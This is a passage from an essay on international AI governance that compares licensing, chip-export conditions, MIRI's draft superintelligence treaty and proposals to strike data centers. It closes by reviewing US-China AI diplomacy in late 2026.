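Narayanan and Kapoor also think licensing could make AI more dangerous by leaving a few companies in control of it. If thousands of products rely on one model, a single security flaw affects all of them. If many employers screen applicants with the same model, one error may get a person rejected by all of them. The companies that own the models would also strongly influence which opinions people encounter. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather have many academics, companies and nonprofits build and test advanced models, though they accept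 that open models need guardrails.

Koonin ranks AI and earlier dangerous technologies by how easily outsiders can detect them. Nuclear weapons are the easiest to detect, because they need large plants and rare materials that inspectors can visit and count. Biological weapons are harder to detect because they need less equipment, but a company that makes DNA to order can notice a dangerous sequence, and a government that vaccinates its population against an unusual disease may reveal its plans. Koonin considers AI the hardest to detect, and writes that a bedroom or a bunker could serve as the laboratory. The knowledge is public, the chips have many uses, and a training run on rented computers looks like weather forecasting from outside.

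Koonin's second argument is that countries break agreements that burden them too heavily. He cites climate treaties, which have achieved far less than they promised, and expects AI treaties to do worse because AI brings military power as well as wealth. Democracies would comply visibly, while closed authoritarian states could cheat in secret, so a treaty might restrain only the more trustworthy side. Third, AI already helps doctors, farmers and scientists, and he doubts that any government could keep denying them better versions.

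He supports some oversight. He would make American laboratories keep records of their models' abilities, tests and incidents for a government body to read in confidence, but they would not need approval to release a model. He would put more effort into protecting infrastructure from AI attacks, and would fund research into how models work internally so that future regulators have more to inspect. He wants the United States to stay ahead because he expects someone to build these systems whatever any one country does.

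Koonin's detectability argument is too broad to cover the largest projects. His example of a model that is hard to detect has 70 billion parameters. Training it on 15 trillion tokens would take 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below a 10^25 threshold, and would cost about $9 million at $2 per chip-hour. That run would need more hardware than fits in a bedroom, and a run of 10^26 operations is an industrial project. But inspectors would still need job records and training transcripts, and a foreign government could refuse to provide either.

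### How much an imperfect law can achieve

Supporters of licensing reply that very few organizations can build frontier AI. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thinks governments could concentrate on five to ten of the world's biggest companies. He also points out that the chip supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers, while each type of sensitive item on the international nuclear suppliers' list has 6 to 59.

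Belfield assumed that progress would keep depending mainly on more computing power, and expected frontier training runs to cost billions of dollars. He acknowledged that his proposals would be much less compelling if training methods improved significantly or if developers learned to spread training across many sites. Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models is evidence that training methods are improving significantly. Few companies are at the frontier so far, but the need for computing power may not be enough to keep others out.

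Another reply is that a delay of a few years could be very useful. If an unlicensed group can use only a hundredth of a licensed developer's compute, it would need about 2.6 years at the sixfold annual rate to match the developer's present model, which is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's "few years". Software companies could use the time to fix flaws found with the licensed model, and researchers could learn how to control such models before reckless people had them. The delay would achieve much less if everyone just waited.

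Supporters also argue that a law can reduce harm without stopping every offender, as building codes do. How much it reduces harm depends on which developers it stops. If eight careful developers each have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, two reckless ones each have a 10 percent chance, and these chances are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 25 percent. Stopping all eight careful developers lowers it only to 19 percent, while stopping the two reckless ones lowers it to 8 percent.

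Koonin's warning about restraining the trustworthy side is partly right, as these invented numbers illustrate. A licensing law that mostly delayed careful companies would do little good, and could do harm if it also let reckless ones take the lead. But a license can make a company more careful without stopping it, and some of the most reckless developers may be large, visible companies against which the law is easy to enforce.

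### Models that anyone can already download

Licensing cannot recall model weights the public already has. People can keep running an open model on their own machines and train it further to remove its safeguards. Even changes too small to need a permit can make a model more dangerous.

Many strong open models would not have needed a permit under a threshold of 10^25 training operations. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, both at or below half the threshold.

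By late 2026, the best open models were Chinese. When Amazon released its open model Ergo on December 1 as an American alternative, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro outscored it on two coding tests, The Rundown AI reported. In November, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese open models because they were cheap, effective and easy to customize. According to The Record, the chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They wanted to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

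An American licensing law could make this dependence worse. American developers would need permission for their largest open models, while Chinese developers could keep publishing theirs, so American businesses would have even more reason to use the Chinese models. Congress could forbid businesses to use unlicensed foreign models, and companies such as Airbnb would presumably obey, but the ban would not stop criminals who had already downloaded them.

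Officials can do more about future open models than about those already released. A license could require developers to filter a model's training data before publishing its weights. For models already in circulation, it is better to invest in defenses that work whichever model an attacker uses, such as fixing software flaws and screening DNA orders. Extending the rules to new Chinese models would require an agreement with China.

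### Making chip exports conditional on oversight

Belfield proposes using access to chips to persuade other countries to regulate. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, a country could import the most advanced AI chips only if an international agency had certified its rules for frontier AI. Inside each country, only companies that accepted oversight could accumulate enough chips for a frontier training run. He models the agreement on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries get help with nuclear energy if they give up nuclear weapons and accept inspections.

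The agency would write safety standards, check that developers followed them, and help more countries share in AI's benefits. It could start by comparing companies' published promises with what outside testers found, and later monitor chips remotely and send auditors to data centers. Belfield accepts the objection that a finished AI model, unlike uranium, is intangible software, but he replies that training one takes expensive equipment and a lot of power. He also mentions a competing design that would certify whole countries, as international aviation bodies do, instead of inspecting companies and sites.

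Conditional exports would work best on countries that want American-designed chips and cannot make their own, such as those in Southeast Asia where Chinese companies rent computing power. They would work less well on China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China could buy Nvidia's second-tier H200 with a license but had ordered few while it tried to develop its own chips (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). If China is many years behind, as Bessent thought was probable, the United States still has some leverage, but conditions on chip sales cannot influence a country that chooses not to buy the chips.

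### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI's proposal is much stricter than a licensing system because it aims to stop progress toward superintelligence, perhaps for decades. It starts with the United States and China, since neither could achieve much alone. MIRI's researchers estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

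The treaty described in MIRI's *Summary* (2026) would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and further training of existing models above 10^23. Runs above 10^22 would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. At the speed assumed earlier, a group with 16 unmonitored H100s could reach the approval threshold in 18 days, but would need nearly five years to reach the 10^24 limit.

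The treaty would also restrict research on more efficient training and better AI chips, so that these limits stay effective. Existing models and specialized systems, such as those for medical diagnosis, would remain in use. The restrictions support part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. The halt MIRI wants would last much longer than a few years, and it would require governments to monitor clusters the size of a well-funded university laboratory's and forbid some scientific work.

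A technical body would track chips and run inspections under an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Countries could request inspections at short notice and would have five days to answer an inquiry about a possible violation. The council would approve inspections and act by unanimous consent, so either country could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. The draft partly compensates for this by having each country's intelligence agencies watch the other. A country could leave after 12 months' notice, during which the others could act to ensure that it did not keep the means to build superintelligence.

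MIRI's researchers acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. They also acknowledge that the treaty would give up the American lead in AI, forgo useful technology, risk leaking secrets through inspections, and create some openings for authoritarian power. A related text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and warns that its authors are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law.

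### Attacking data centers

In a March 2023 TIME article, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known case for using force. He called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of chips, he wrote, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. He later said he meant governments enforcing an agreement, not private violence or a nuclear first strike.

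His conclusion follows from his premise that a superintelligence built with present methods would almost certainly kill everyone, since even a terrible war that left survivors would then be the lesser evil. Someone who puts the danger from a particular data center at one in a thousand would judge an attack on a nuclear-armed country very differently. Those ordering a strike would also have to know what the site was doing, and evidence from satellites and power use often points to innocent sites.

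Article XII of MIRI's draft agreement lets countries respond to credible evidence of a superintelligence project with trade restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It allows targeted cyber or military attacks only in an emergency or after other measures have failed. The attacker would have to explain its reasons publicly, limit harm to others and end the attack once the project stopped. The Executive Council would then review whether the attack had been necessary and proportionate. MIRI argues that frightened governments might attack anyway, so it is better to agree on limits and alternatives beforehand.

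In 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded from Iraqi sources that the attack delayed one route to a bomb but led Saddam Hussein to commit far more people and money to a secret program. A strike on a data center could have the same effect. It would stop any unfinished training there but, like a police raid, would not reach copies of the weights stored elsewhere. The threat of a strike is most believable against a weak country with one large site, and least believable against China or the United States, the countries most able to build superintelligence.

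### The American and Chinese positions in autumn 2026

President Trump rejected international regulation of AI in his speech to the United Nations on September 22. He said the United States opposed any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, and that he did not want to stifle something "bigger than the industrial revolution" (Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026)). Earlier that day, Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks.

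Two days later, Xi Jinping visited the White House and said that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The countries then agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to begin a regular dialogue. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The dialogue is called the Super Intelligence Dialogue because Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence". The name does not imply that either country has agreed to limit superintelligence in MIRI's sense.

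At the same summit, the White House welcomed China's decision to add export controls on two more chemicals used to make fentanyl, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The two governments announced no comparable controls on AI chips.

Before the leaders met again in November, Bessent said the dialogue would cover sharing methods for testing AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On November 16 the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent abroad. Three days later, in Shenzhen, Trump again opposed global rules and Xi again asked for cooperation on safety. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting mentions no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules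 as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI.

MIRI expects any treaty to develop in stages, and the incident channel resembles an early stage in which officials set up secure communications. In that stage, the United States and China would also disclose information about their most capable systems and notify each other before major training runs, but they have announced neither step. Xi has spoken more favorably of international rules than Trump has, but his statements do not commit China to limiting its own training runs or admitting foreign inspectors. The United States is restricting China's access to chips to stay ahead, whereas Belfield proposes offering it chips in return for oversight. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in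 mid-December, with tariffs among the unresolved issues.
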